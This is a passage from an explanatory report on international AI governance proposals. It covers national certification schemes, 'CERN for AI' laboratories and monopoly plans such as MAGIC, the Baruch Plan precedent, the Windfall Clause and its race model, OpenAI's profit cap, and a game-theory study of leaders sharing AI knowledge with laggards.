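The scheme offers the leading countries several benefits. Their companies would face similar rules in every market, and foreign competitors could not gain an advantage by neglecting safety. The companies' secrets would stay with their own countries' regulators. The leading countries might also get reserved seats on the governing board, as the countries most advanced in nuclear technology do at the IAEA.

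The threat of exclusion is much weaker against the leading AI producers than against Norland. According to the figures Trager and colleagues use, the United States produced 16 significant machine-learning systems in 2022, Britain eight, China three, and no other country more than two. If the United States refused to join, certified countries would have to bar American AI, including much of what their own companies use. The ban would hurt them at least as much as it hurt the Americans. They could not withhold many chips from the United States either, since American companies design most of the advanced ones.

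Trager and colleagues recognise that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear weapons. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the scheme by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting with a few major players and letting their trade rules draw in the rest. This could work if the United States were one of them. Without it, the founders would not have enough of the market to draw in the rest. The American government rejected global AI structures in September 2026, so it is unlikely to join for now.

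### Certification in late 2026

No international organisation appears to certify countries' regulation of AI, and no countries seem to have agreed to recognise one another's rules for frontier AI as equivalent. Governments have not even settled the standards an auditor would apply, as Guterres's appeal to them in November showed.

An international AI standard and a system for assessing whole countries both exist, but separately. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, was still a draft when Trager and colleagues wrote and was published in December 2023. Auditors use it to certify companies and other organisations, not countries. The European Union assesses whole countries, but for data protection. If it finds a country's privacy law adequate, companies can send personal data there without extra safeguards. The EU writes the standard and also judges everyone else by it, and an international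 organisation should avoid giving one side both roles.

The United States came closest to implementing the export side of the scheme. In January 2025 it issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips, but it abandoned the rule in May. The tiers mostly reflected a country's relations with the United States, and good AI regulation alone would not have moved a country to a higher tier.

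In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer (2025) recommends that the European Union lead a new organisation because of its regulatory experience and credibility abroad. Foreign companies want access to the EU market, but closing it to uncertified AI would currently cut European companies off from most of the best models.

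## Joint international research projects

Certification would leave the building of advanced AI to companies, with governments supervising them. Other proposals would move some of the work into a laboratory that governments own together, usually under the name "CERN for AI". Few of CERN's member states could afford its particle accelerators alone, and physicists from many countries run experiments on them and publish the results. People have applied the comparison to three very different projects:

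- an open laboratory that does AI research for public purposes and shares the results
- a safety laboratory that tries to make AI reliable and hard to misuse, while companies go on building the most capable models
- a monopoly, the only organisation in the world with permission to build the most advanced AI

The open laboratory is the closest to the original CERN model. Only CERN has a machine like its largest accelerator, because building one is so expensive. No law stops anyone else from doing so.

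### The early proposals

According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a CERN for AI at a summit in Geneva in 2017. *Why we need a CERN for AI* (Hill, 2018) reports his argument that teaching machines to read would take expertise from several branches of AI, more than any single university laboratory could gather. He argued that Google and Facebook had the resources but concentrated on advertising and monitoring content. Philipp Slusallek complained that most AI groups worked in isolation.

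The idea of an open laboratory took a more official form in 2019, when *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, by Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, recommended three bodies to a UN panel led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. One was a UN AI Research Organisation (UNAIRO), which governments would fund from a common pool. It would mainly build AI in the public interest, for example to help meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and could also do basic research on AI techniques in as safe a setting as possible. The proposal did not specify a budget, size or location.

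An early proposal for joint safety research was much smaller. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, studied situations in which developers' private interests conflict with everyone's interest in safe AI. For example, everyone benefits from safety research regardless of who funds it, so each developer is tempted to let others pay. *International AI Institutions* reports that they suggested a clearinghouse for AI research, which could correct underinvestment in safety, ethics and basic science. A clearinghouse might not need its own supercomputer or a large staff.

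The case for a monopoly on hazardous AI development began with a calculation of risk in Dewey's *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015). Dewey considered a future in which any AI project might suddenly produce a system far beyond human control. If each project has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 37% after 100 projects and 13% after 200. Dewey therefore looked for ways to end the period of risk, and found four plausible, including international coordination. Governments would coordinate through a joint project with a monopoly on hazardous AI development. This would reduce the number of projects to one, but that project would presumably train many models, so it would have to be more careful than its competitors would have been.

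### The Baruch Plan

Dewey's precedent was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to prevent a nuclear arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace it to a report by a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group thought inspections alone could not keep the world safe, so it wanted a UN Atomic Development Authority to control all the raw material for bombs and carry out every activity with military uses. States could still run power plants. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan, made the group's proposal harsher. Violators would face swift punishment that no country could veto, and the Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources before the United States gave up any bombs. Ten countries voted for the plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

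Influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on the bomb, which is encouraging for people who want radical measures on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that extreme proposals can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. But they doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the American plan, because any monitoring open enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence.

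They also list reasons why AI may be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop it, and knowledge of it is widespread. Its military value also has no obvious limit, whereas a country that can already retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs.

*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, treats the failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit, and recommends making it politically easier for them to do so. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Nuclear history supports this view, since governments eventually agreed on the much weaker IAEA.

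### The versions of 2023

LAION, a non-profit network that releases open AI models and data, asked the United States and its allies to build a supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. The work would be open source, and democratically elected institutions in the participating countries could oversee it. Slusallek had spoken of benefits for all humans, and UNAIRO would have belonged to the UN. LAION's facility would publish its work for everyone, but it would belong to one group of allies.

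Ho and colleagues proposed the safety laboratory, which they called the AI Safety Project. It would have large amounts of compute, its own engineers, and access to advanced models under agreements with the companies that built them. Because countries disagree about how dangerous AI is, Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project and others to join later. The project would publish its safety findings. Members could own commercially valuable inventions jointly or license them cheaply, an arrangement with a precedent at CERN.

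Ho and colleagues cite two 2023 sources for earlier proposals of this kind: an interview with Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and Samuel Hammond's call for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety". They do not cite de Neufville and Baum.

Ian Hogarth's April 2023 essay described a version of the monopoly, which he called the island. Researchers would work on the most powerful AI in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Governments would outlaw all other attempts, and nothing would leave the island for commercial use until the researchers had proved it safe.

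In October, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, described an institution that could do this:

1. Member states ban training runs above a set amount of compute everywhere outside MAGIC. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations.
2. They order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs, and they verify one another's enforcement.
3. They track AI chips and restrict exports to countries that stay out or break the rules.
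4. MAGIC experiments with models about as capable as GPT-4 and tries to build equally capable ones that are provably safe.
5. If it succeeds, it slowly moves on to more capable models. If it fails, it stops and waits for new evidence or a breakthrough.

Google's PaLM had already exceeded this limit in 2022, so the ban would have covered models that companies knew how to build. Trager and colleagues had used the same figure only as a threshold for licensing. *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, adds that a global cap would let MAGIC's researchers work without being drawn into a race.

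| | Open laboratory | Safety laboratory | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | UNAIRO (2019) | Research clearinghouse (2021) | Dewey's joint project (2015) |
| 2023 version | LAION's facility | AI Safety Project | Hogarth's island; MAGIC |
| Main resource in 2023 | Its own chips | Access to companies' models | Sole right to train large models |
| Results | Open to everyone | Safety findings are public | Released only when shown to be safe |
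| Effect on companies | They carry on | They carry on and supply models | They stop advanced development |

The monopoly proposals are very similar, but there is little evidence that one led to another. Hausenloy and colleagues cite Hogarth's essay only as one of several calls for international governance, and they cite neither Dewey nor the Baruch Plan. Ho and colleagues cite Zaidi and Dafoe's study, but as background for their Frontier AI Collaborative, a body that would share access to AI.

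The open laboratory is easier to trace to earlier work, because Marcus argued for it in both periods. CLAIRE, a European research network that Slusallek helped to found, has a page called *CERN for AI*. It lists 15 texts on the subject from 2017 to 2020, none from 2021 or 2022, and 11 from June to October 2023. A campaign's own list is bound to be incomplete, but this one suggests that discussion of the idea faded and then resumed after ChatGPT's release.

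### Costs and company models

The original argument for a joint project no longer held when the idea came back. In 2018 Marcus argued that companies were too busy with advertising to make major breakthroughs. By 2023 companies had made them, spending sums that public laboratories could rarely match. Ho and colleagues illustrate the cost of staying at the frontier with a press report on a four-year, $5 billion plan by Anthropic, then a fairly new company. UNAIRO's supporters had not needed to say how many chips it would own, but that number was central to LAION's proposal.

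A joint laboratory now had to compete with the companies, borrow their models or shut down their most advanced work. Borrowing is the cheapest option, but it would give companies a large say in what the AI Safety Project could study, because they could refuse access to a new model or forbid the most revealing experiments. MAGIC avoids this dependence only by assuming that governments would ban the companies' most advanced work, which is asking much more of them than funding.

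### Would a joint laboratory work?

Ho and colleagues worry that their proposed project would draw safety researchers away from AI companies. Researchers may understand a model better when they work beside the people building it, and a company that lost its safety staff might become less careful. They suggest letting company researchers hold a second post at the project, and they hope its prestige and equipment would attract people who do not yet work on safety. Second posts look workable, though some of the project's staff would still be paid by the firms whose models they study. The concern about drawing researchers away from companies doesn't apply to MAGIC, because no company would be building frontier models.

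Leaks are a more serious problem. A visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, collect its answers to imitate it, or learn enough about its design to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues propose limiting membership and dividing up sensitive information. They also point out that much of the work doesn't need full access. Researchers can test a model's behaviour online, and those who study its inner workings need the weights but may be able to use an older model. This is a good reply if older models behave like the newest ones. It doesn't address the risk in LAION's proposal, because LAION wanted to publish its work, which would make it available to careless and malicious users too.

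MAGIC would put the world's most advanced models in one place. Hausenloy and colleagues would isolate its systems from the internet, monitor the private lives of its scientists and threaten those who revealed secrets with prison. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that such secrecy is possible. The example is weak because, although the project was hidden from the American public, Soviet spies inside it passed details of the bomb to Moscow.

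Kaushik and Korda had a different objection to a Manhattan Project for AI safety. The original had a single goal, whereas AI researchers have "ten thousand different ideas" of what safety means and how to achieve it. Kaushik and Korda also thought a large government programme could not massively speed up the research.

CERN is a better precedent here than the Manhattan Project, because separate teams use its accelerators for separate experiments. A safety laboratory could likewise offer chips and models to groups that disagree with one another. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of approaches would probably speed up progress, and they allow for a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although this would make the project somewhat less secure. But someone at MAGIC would still have to decide when a model was safe enough for work to begin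 on the next one. Without an agreed definition of safety, the project might never advance, or its member governments might decide by bargaining.

A monopoly would also concentrate power. Miotti and Wasil promise democratic oversight, and Hausenloy and colleagues want every country to be able to join. But they admit that wide membership conflicts with security, and suggest that many countries take part in the ban but only a few in the most sensitive research. A country could therefore give up its own advanced AI without being allowed to see what MAGIC was doing. In return, it would get greater safety and a share of the economic benefits.

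The American planners of 1946 wanted to spread the Atomic Development Authority's plants among several countries, so that no one state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. MAGIC's preferred design is a single site in a neutral country such as Singapore. If the treaty failed, states would be tempted to seize that site. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends preparing for stolen model weights and internal power grabs, and having a separate team estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage of development. These precautions might stop a reckless director but would be less effective against the governments in charge of the project.

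Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to their proposal. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would start with national bans and build a treaty on them. They quote Lennart Heim, who studies compute, as estimating that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model, which makes the plan a little less far-fetched.

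### Joint projects in 2026

Europe has done the most to pursue the open version. In July 2024 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources similarly to CERN, according to The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU's 'last chance'* (2024). In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a programme that includes several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, the number LAION had asked for. Switzerland has also compared a network called ICAIN to CERN.

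Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission has claimed to deliver a CERN for AI but has fallen far short. CERN's 12 founding countries gave it autonomy, a long life and their trust, which a computing centre does not automatically have. *CERN for AI*, a design by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, would give Europe something closer to a laboratory, with one centre for researchers and one to five for computing. The EU, its member countries and private partners would pay for most of it. Like-minded countries outside the EU could join, but the plan aims partly to keep Europe competitive, which was not the purpose of UNAIRO.

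No international safety laboratory on the scale of the proposed AI Safety Project appears to exist. National safety institutes do some of the work proposed for it, and they too need the companies' cooperation. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues, has since argued for a larger project. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a single civilian effort, which could be spread over several sites, to develop AI with the pooled resources of many countries and companies.

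The monopoly remains a proposal, and American opposition makes it unlikely for now. Some people who share the fears behind MAGIC have turned to other plans. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours, 2026) introduces a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI and verify that both comply. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on safety. Like MAGIC, the plan would slow development, but it is meant to spread control of the technology widely.

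## Sharing the profits of advanced AI

The MAGIC proposal offers member countries a share of the economic benefits in return for giving up advanced AI of their own. An older proposal would leave the technology with companies and have them share only the profits.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested sharing the profits in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. Under what he called the common good principle, anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for everyone's good and be guided by moral ideals that most people accept. Bostrom thought a firm might meet the demand for sharing, and still make money, by adopting a "windfall clause". Its shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year, and anything above that would go to everyone on Earth, in equal shares or by some other widely accepted rule. A state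 could similarly promise that if its economy ever exceeded, say, 90% of the world economy, it would distribute the excess evenly among everyone.

Bostrom expected people and organisations to adopt the principle voluntarily at first. Governments could write it into laws and treaties later, once it had been turned into verifiable requirements. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he wanted to start early because nobody yet knew who would gain most. A firm with a tiny chance of making a trillion dollars gives up almost nothing by promising to share it, but the same promise would be very expensive for a firm about to make the money.

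Bostrom later developed the moral case with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. According to one reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, their main argument is that advanced AI exposes everyone to the risk of catastrophe, whether or not they agreed to it, so everyone should get a share of any gain. The share could be very small. In the summary's example, 0.00001% of output might give every person $40,000 a year, though the economy would have to be roughly 30 million times its current size.

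### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) turned Bostrom's suggestion into a detailed legal and economic design. An Oxford submission to the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, describes the report as extending a concept from *Superintelligence*. Dafoe and Flynn were among the report's six authors, who also thanked Bostrom for his help.

A firm would sign a binding contract before it had any serious prospect of enormous profits. The other party would be a distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it for the public good. The amount due each year would depend on the firm's profits before tax, including those of its subsidiaries, as a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The report suggests these rates as an illustration:

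| Profits as a share of GWP | Share of the profits in this bracket that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Windfall profits begin at about 1% of gross world product (GWP), and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned that much. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of GWP. Only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had reached the second bracket.

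They wanted any payment formula to have six properties, and checked their own rates against each:

| Property | Meaning | How the illustrative rates provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders can easily check what the firm owes | They work like income tax brackets |
| Scale-sensitivity | Payments depend on the size of the world economy | The thresholds are shares of GWP |
| Adequacy | Payments are large enough for the problems they address | The top rates are 20% and 50% |
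| Pre-windfall commitment | The firm pays a little before the windfall arrives | The second bracket has a 1% rate |
| Incentive alignment | Earning more always leaves the firm with more | It keeps at least half of every extra dollar |
| Competitiveness | Signing does not ruin the firm's chances against its rivals | High rates apply only to extremely successful firms |

The small early payments also have a legal purpose. A firm that had made them for years would find it hard to claim later that it never intended the contract to be binding.

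### What a very profitable firm would pay

Suppose a firm's profits equal 2% of GWP. It pays nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%:

(0 × 0.1%) + (0.01 × 0.9%) + (0.2 × 1%) = 0.209% of GWP

In a world economy of $100 trillion, somewhat smaller than today's, a firm earning $2 trillion would donate $209 billion, or about 10% of its profits. Nearly all of the donation would come from the part of its profits above $1 trillion. The share rises slowly as the firm grows. A firm earning 10% of GWP would give about 18% of its profits, still far less than under Bostrom's version, in which everything above the ceiling goes to humanity.

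O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors of an American company can promise such sums even though they must act in its interests, because courts should judge a decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth far less. Nobody could have known then that the options would bring him more than $5.3 billion.

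They considered a firm that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. With a 10% annual discount, the expected cost of the promise in 2019 would be about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

That low figure depends mostly on the 41-year wait. If the same firm expected its windfall in ten years, the same calculation would give about $17 billion, and a 10% chance of a windfall would raise this to $170 billion. A clause that seemed cheap in 2020 could therefore become unaffordable within a few years, even if its terms stayed the same. The report warns that firms will become less willing to sign as a windfall gets closer.

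### Where the money would go

O'Keefe and colleagues outlined three bodies that could distribute the profits. A fund run by experts in fields such as public health and economics could pay for the projects that do the most good. A "Windfall Trust" could treat every living person as an equal beneficiary. Another fund could use AI to pursue the UN's development goals, with governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives on its board.

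Companies have offered to share a windfall before. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium mining in the Belgian Congo while the United States was developing the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

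### How the clause could make a race safer

O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with inequality and unemployment. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether the clause might also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They added it to a model of an AI race that Bostrom had helped develop.

Each firm in the model has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster, which would leave every firm with nothing. A third variable, enmity (*e*), measures how much firms dislike losing. When *e* is 0, a firm values a rival's victory as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

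When firms know one another's capabilities, the winner chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A small lead or strong enmity therefore makes the race more dangerous.

The clause adds two variables. The winner donates a share *τ* of the prize, and *d* measures how much firms dislike the donation, on the same scale as *e*. The race then proceeds as if enmity had fallen to

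*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

Some of the prize goes to causes that the loser also values, so losing matters less and the leading firm can be more careful. The next table applies the formulas to a race in which the leader is ahead by 0.2, *e* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2. A payoff of 1 means winning the whole prize without a disaster.

| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
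|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 44% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 66% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Even the winner of the race does better by giving away two thirds of the prize, because sharing makes a disaster less likely and the prize is worthless after one. But the illustrative rates sketched by O'Keefe and colleagues would take only about 10% from a firm earning 2% of gross world product, which would hardly change the race. A clause designed for safety would have to take a much larger share.

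The result also depends on several conditions. Every competitor must sign, and Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only when all of them have. Firms must believe that the winner will pay. There must be a single winner, and it must be impossible to earn a windfall without risking disaster. Firms must not dislike the donations too much. In the paper's standard case, with two firms and an *e* of 0.5, pledging the whole prize in advance benefits both firms as long as *d* is no higher than about 0.4.

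This limit usually rises as the race gets more dangerous, for example when more firms take part, because a safer race is then worth more to all of them. Firms often have an even stronger reason to sign once they know who is ahead, but a leader so far ahead that it would be completely safe anyway would gain nothing from signing. Getting everyone to sign seems the hardest condition to meet, since Chinese companies would have to sign as well as American ones.

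### Would the winner pay?

A firm that owed money under the clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. The AI researcher Jan Leike argued in 2020 that a firm making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for one year. His figures fit Bostrom's version, which caps the profit a firm can keep at $1 trillion a year. Under the illustrative rates, in a $100 trillion economy, the same firm would owe about $2.3 trillion, so it would still have a strong incentive to contest the clause.

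One reply in the online discussion of his critique, *Jan Leike*, was that extra spending on lawyers eventually stops helping, and the case then depends on the judge and the evidence. Paolo Bova added that governments would also have grown wealthier, so the firm would not be the only rich party. Cullen O'Keefe suggested borrowing protections from loan contracts, such as rules on accounting and on where the firm may be based, and turning the right to payment into a financial security. These precautions are sensible for a firm that still obeys the courts, but they would do little against one that could bribe or threaten officials, a danger the 2020 report itself raises.

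Courts might also struggle to decide how much compensation to award if a firm broke its promise. If the firm abandoned the clause years before making a large profit, a judge would have to value a small chance of an enormous payment. A post on English law, *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, warns that the compensation would probably fall well short of the expected loss, and recommends letting experts chosen in advance set the amount. Its author shelved the project in 2023, so some of the legal groundwork for the clause remains unfinished.

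A firm might also try to evade the clause. In a study of mining and oil companies, Chiocchetti and Moreau Kastler (2025) found that about 17% of windfall profits between 2016 and 2023 moved to tax havens, and that companies shifted more profit when prices boomed. An AI firm would have similar motives. Unlike most taxes, however, the clause counts a group's profits wherever the group earns them, so moving money to a subsidiary in a haven would not reduce the payment. O'Keefe and colleagues also considered a firm that sells its AI to a company outside the agreement. The sale price would count as profit, and the firm would owe a share of it. They accepted that lawyers would probably find other loopholes.

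### Who would choose the recipients?

Larks argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of successful firms and so give them a reason to move faster. An ordinary chief executive owns only part of a company's profits, but one who could direct its donations might control a far larger sum and gain prestige from giving it away.

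The 2020 report suggests giving firms some influence over how the money is spent, to encourage them to sign. It also notes that American courts have let managers direct corporate gifts to their favourite charities.

The objection is also a problem for Bova and colleagues, who assume that winners and losers value the donations equally. If the winner can spend the money on its favourite causes, its rivals may dislike the donation as much as losing. The clause would then not reduce enmity. An independent distributor is therefore necessary for the safety argument, although it might make the clause less attractive to the people who have to sign it.

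### The missing role for states

Bostrom had included states in his suggestion, but O'Keefe and colleagues focused on private firms because they led AI development and faced the hardest legal questions. Under their clause, a company would decide whether to share its profits and would keep control of the technology.

Governments could instead tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that democratic taxation would often be more legitimate and harder to avoid. They still defended the clause because a few companies would be easier to persuade than many legislatures, and because national taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. Chiocchetti and Moreau Kastler give some support to the second point. They found that governments with more administrative capacity captured significantly larger windfalls from mining and oil, so a poor country might collect little even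 from a company it had the right to tax.

In an earlier conference paper, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested relieving a firm of its obligations if the clause and taxes together became too heavy. The 2020 report tentatively recommended that a well-designed, broadly legitimate global tax should replace the clause. An independent body could decide whether a given tax qualified. O'Keefe and colleagues did not intend the clause to replace taxation, but they doubted that an enforceable tax whose proceeds were distributed worldwide was politically feasible at the time.

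### Profit sharing in 2023

In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguished sharing profits from three other things that companies meant by "democratising" AI: letting more people use it, build it or govern it. They described the Windfall Clause as a middle way between philanthropy, which can be inconsistent, and taxation, which might not be enough if a few companies made enormous profits.

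Seger and colleagues also argued that people have a claim to the profits because companies train generative AI on data that people have produced over centuries. Sharing the profits would recognise that work, whereas the earlier argument relied on the risk that everyone bears. But they did not think that wider distribution was always good in itself, and wanted decisions about it to reflect the wishes of the people affected.

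The main institutional proposals of 2023 made little use of the idea, though several of the people behind them knew it well. Dafoe helped write the Windfall Clause report, *Democratising AI* and the paper by Ho and colleagues. Ben Harack worked on the race model and then on the certification scheme. The Elders asked for benefit sharing as a general aim, without a payment formula.

There are several likely reasons. The clause was a contract for companies to sign, while most of the new proposals were for governments. A firm would owe nothing substantial until its annual profits passed roughly $1 trillion, so the clause gave countries no immediate reason to join an agency. Its supporters had presented it mainly as an answer to inequality, while the 2023 debate was mostly about safety. Poorer countries could also benefit sooner from the technology itself than from a share of profits that might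 never arrive.

Neglecting profit sharing was still a missed opportunity. Most of the proposed inspectorates offered countries without large AI companies no incentive to join, and a legal right to part of any future windfall could have provided one. That right would also have been easier to obtain in 2023 than later, when companies could see the profits coming.

### OpenAI's cap and the later funds

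No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The nearest practical example was OpenAI's profit cap. In 2019 OpenAI changed from a non-profit into a "capped-profit" company, whose first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment. Any profit beyond the caps would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the cap as a precedent. OpenAI also helped fund their report, and O'Keefe had an OpenAI address when it came out.

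OpenAI abandoned the cap in October 2025, when it reorganised as a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

Removing the cap matters most if OpenAI is extraordinarily successful. Suppose an early investor put in $10 million and the stake grew to $5 billion. Under the cap, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the non-profit would have received $4 billion. Now the investor keeps all $5 billion, and the foundation gains only through its own shares. The foundation may well be richer than it would have been under the cap if OpenAI does moderately well, but the public has lost its claim to most of a windfall, the case that worried Bostrom and O'Keefe.

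Other proposals would put the money in a fund for everyone. The Future of Life Institute has been researching a Windfall Trust, which would belong to all of humanity and pay the most economically vulnerable people first. Its starting capital would be a small part of the wealth from AI. The institute had helped to fund the 2020 report, which used the same name for a very similar trust, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

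National proposals are less ambitious. In September 2025 the American senator Mark Kelly proposed an AI Horizon Fund, which would use money from AI companies to support American workers and infrastructure. The following month Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the policies governments might consider if AI caused severe economic disruption.

O'Keefe and colleagues had discussed a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies, pay dividends and give people votes. It would work immediately, without waiting for a trillion-dollar profit, but large stakes would be expensive and company boards might resist. A government could avoid some of these problems by requiring companies to contribute shares or money. But a national fund would mainly pay that country's citizens, and most countries have no leading AI company that could contribute to one.

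## Sharing access to advanced AI

The Windfall Clause relies on companies keeping a promise to give away money. Under other proposals, states that lead in AI would share the technology itself, either by letting other states use it or by teaching them how it works. In return, those states would accept limits on what they build. Each side could stop cooperating if the other cheated, so the bargain would not depend on a court.

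### When rivals would keep the bargain

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, used game theory to find out when two rival states would keep such a bargain with nobody to enforce it. One state, the leader, knows more about AI than the other, the laggard. Both profit from ordinary advances, and both want to be first to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation for good. Neither knows how much knowledge the breakthrough will take. Each round of the game has three steps:

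1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. Research may produce a discovery, an accident that harms both states, or both.
3. The state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to share.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends permanently and they race.

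In one of the paper's cases, a piece of knowledge is worth 0.9 a round. The leader gets all of this if it alone has the knowledge, and each state gets 0.45 if both have it. Doing research lowers a state's payoff by 1 a round and succeeds 40% of the time. Accidents from each state's research lower both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 a round. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 a round and the loser loses 4. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before.

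Suppose the leader has five pieces of knowledge, the laggard has three, and the leader discovers a sixth. Their payoffs from knowledge in the next round depend on whether the leader shares:

- **It shares:** the leader gets (4 × 0.45) + (2 × 0.9) = 3.6, and the laggard gets 1.8.
- **It does not share:** the leader gets (3 × 0.45) + (3 × 0.9) = 4.05, and the laggard gets 1.35.

Refusing to share adds 0.45 to the leader's payoff each round, or about 8.6 over all future rounds. It also starts a race, but if the leader is far ahead, the laggard's accidents would reduce the leader's payoff by less than 3 in total before the breakthrough. A leader will therefore share its discoveries only if it seriously fears losing.

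The laggard would not drop out of a race even with no hope of winning it, because research brings it about 3.4 a round on average and costs 1.25, including accidents. The bargain gives it knowledge at the same rate for nothing, but it has to give up its chance of reaching the breakthrough first. Whether both states accept depends on the gap:

| Gap in pieces of knowledge | Laggard | Leader | Result |
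|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race, since it could easily overtake | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the bargain | Shares | No race |
| 3 or more | Would accept | Prefers not to share | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In the "Hopeless Laggard" effect, a laggard gives up once it is far enough behind. This happens when ordinary advances are worth less, or when accidents are so harmful that even a very distant leader will share to prevent them. The review *International AI Institutions* describes only the Hopeless Laggard effect, which makes the bargain look easier than it is. Under the Goldilocks effect, a laggard with no hope of catching up gets nothing, because the leader has no reason to share with it.

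Surprisingly, lower stakes can also be a problem. If losing lowers a side's payoff by 1 a round instead of 4, no gap works in this example, because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

### Why knowledge can work where cash fails

Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal. If the leader instead made regular payments to the laggard to stay out, the laggard would gain no knowledge, and the gap would grow until the leader could safely stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing earlier, while it still had a chance. The leader would foresee that too, and the deal could collapse before it began. A single large payment would be no better, since the laggard could take it and race anyway.

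Stafford and Trager found that cash works in some cases, including a few where sharing knowledge does not. Sharing knowledge works better than cash when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off.

They also tested the bargain with poor information, in one version where the laggard could do research in secret and another where the leader could hide its discoveries. The bargain held in some cases of each, though a leader with hidden discoveries had to hand over knowledge on a fixed schedule. They did not work out how to measure a "piece" of knowledge in practice, but suggested that the leader could release all its research up to a certain date or disclose particular milestones on a timetable.

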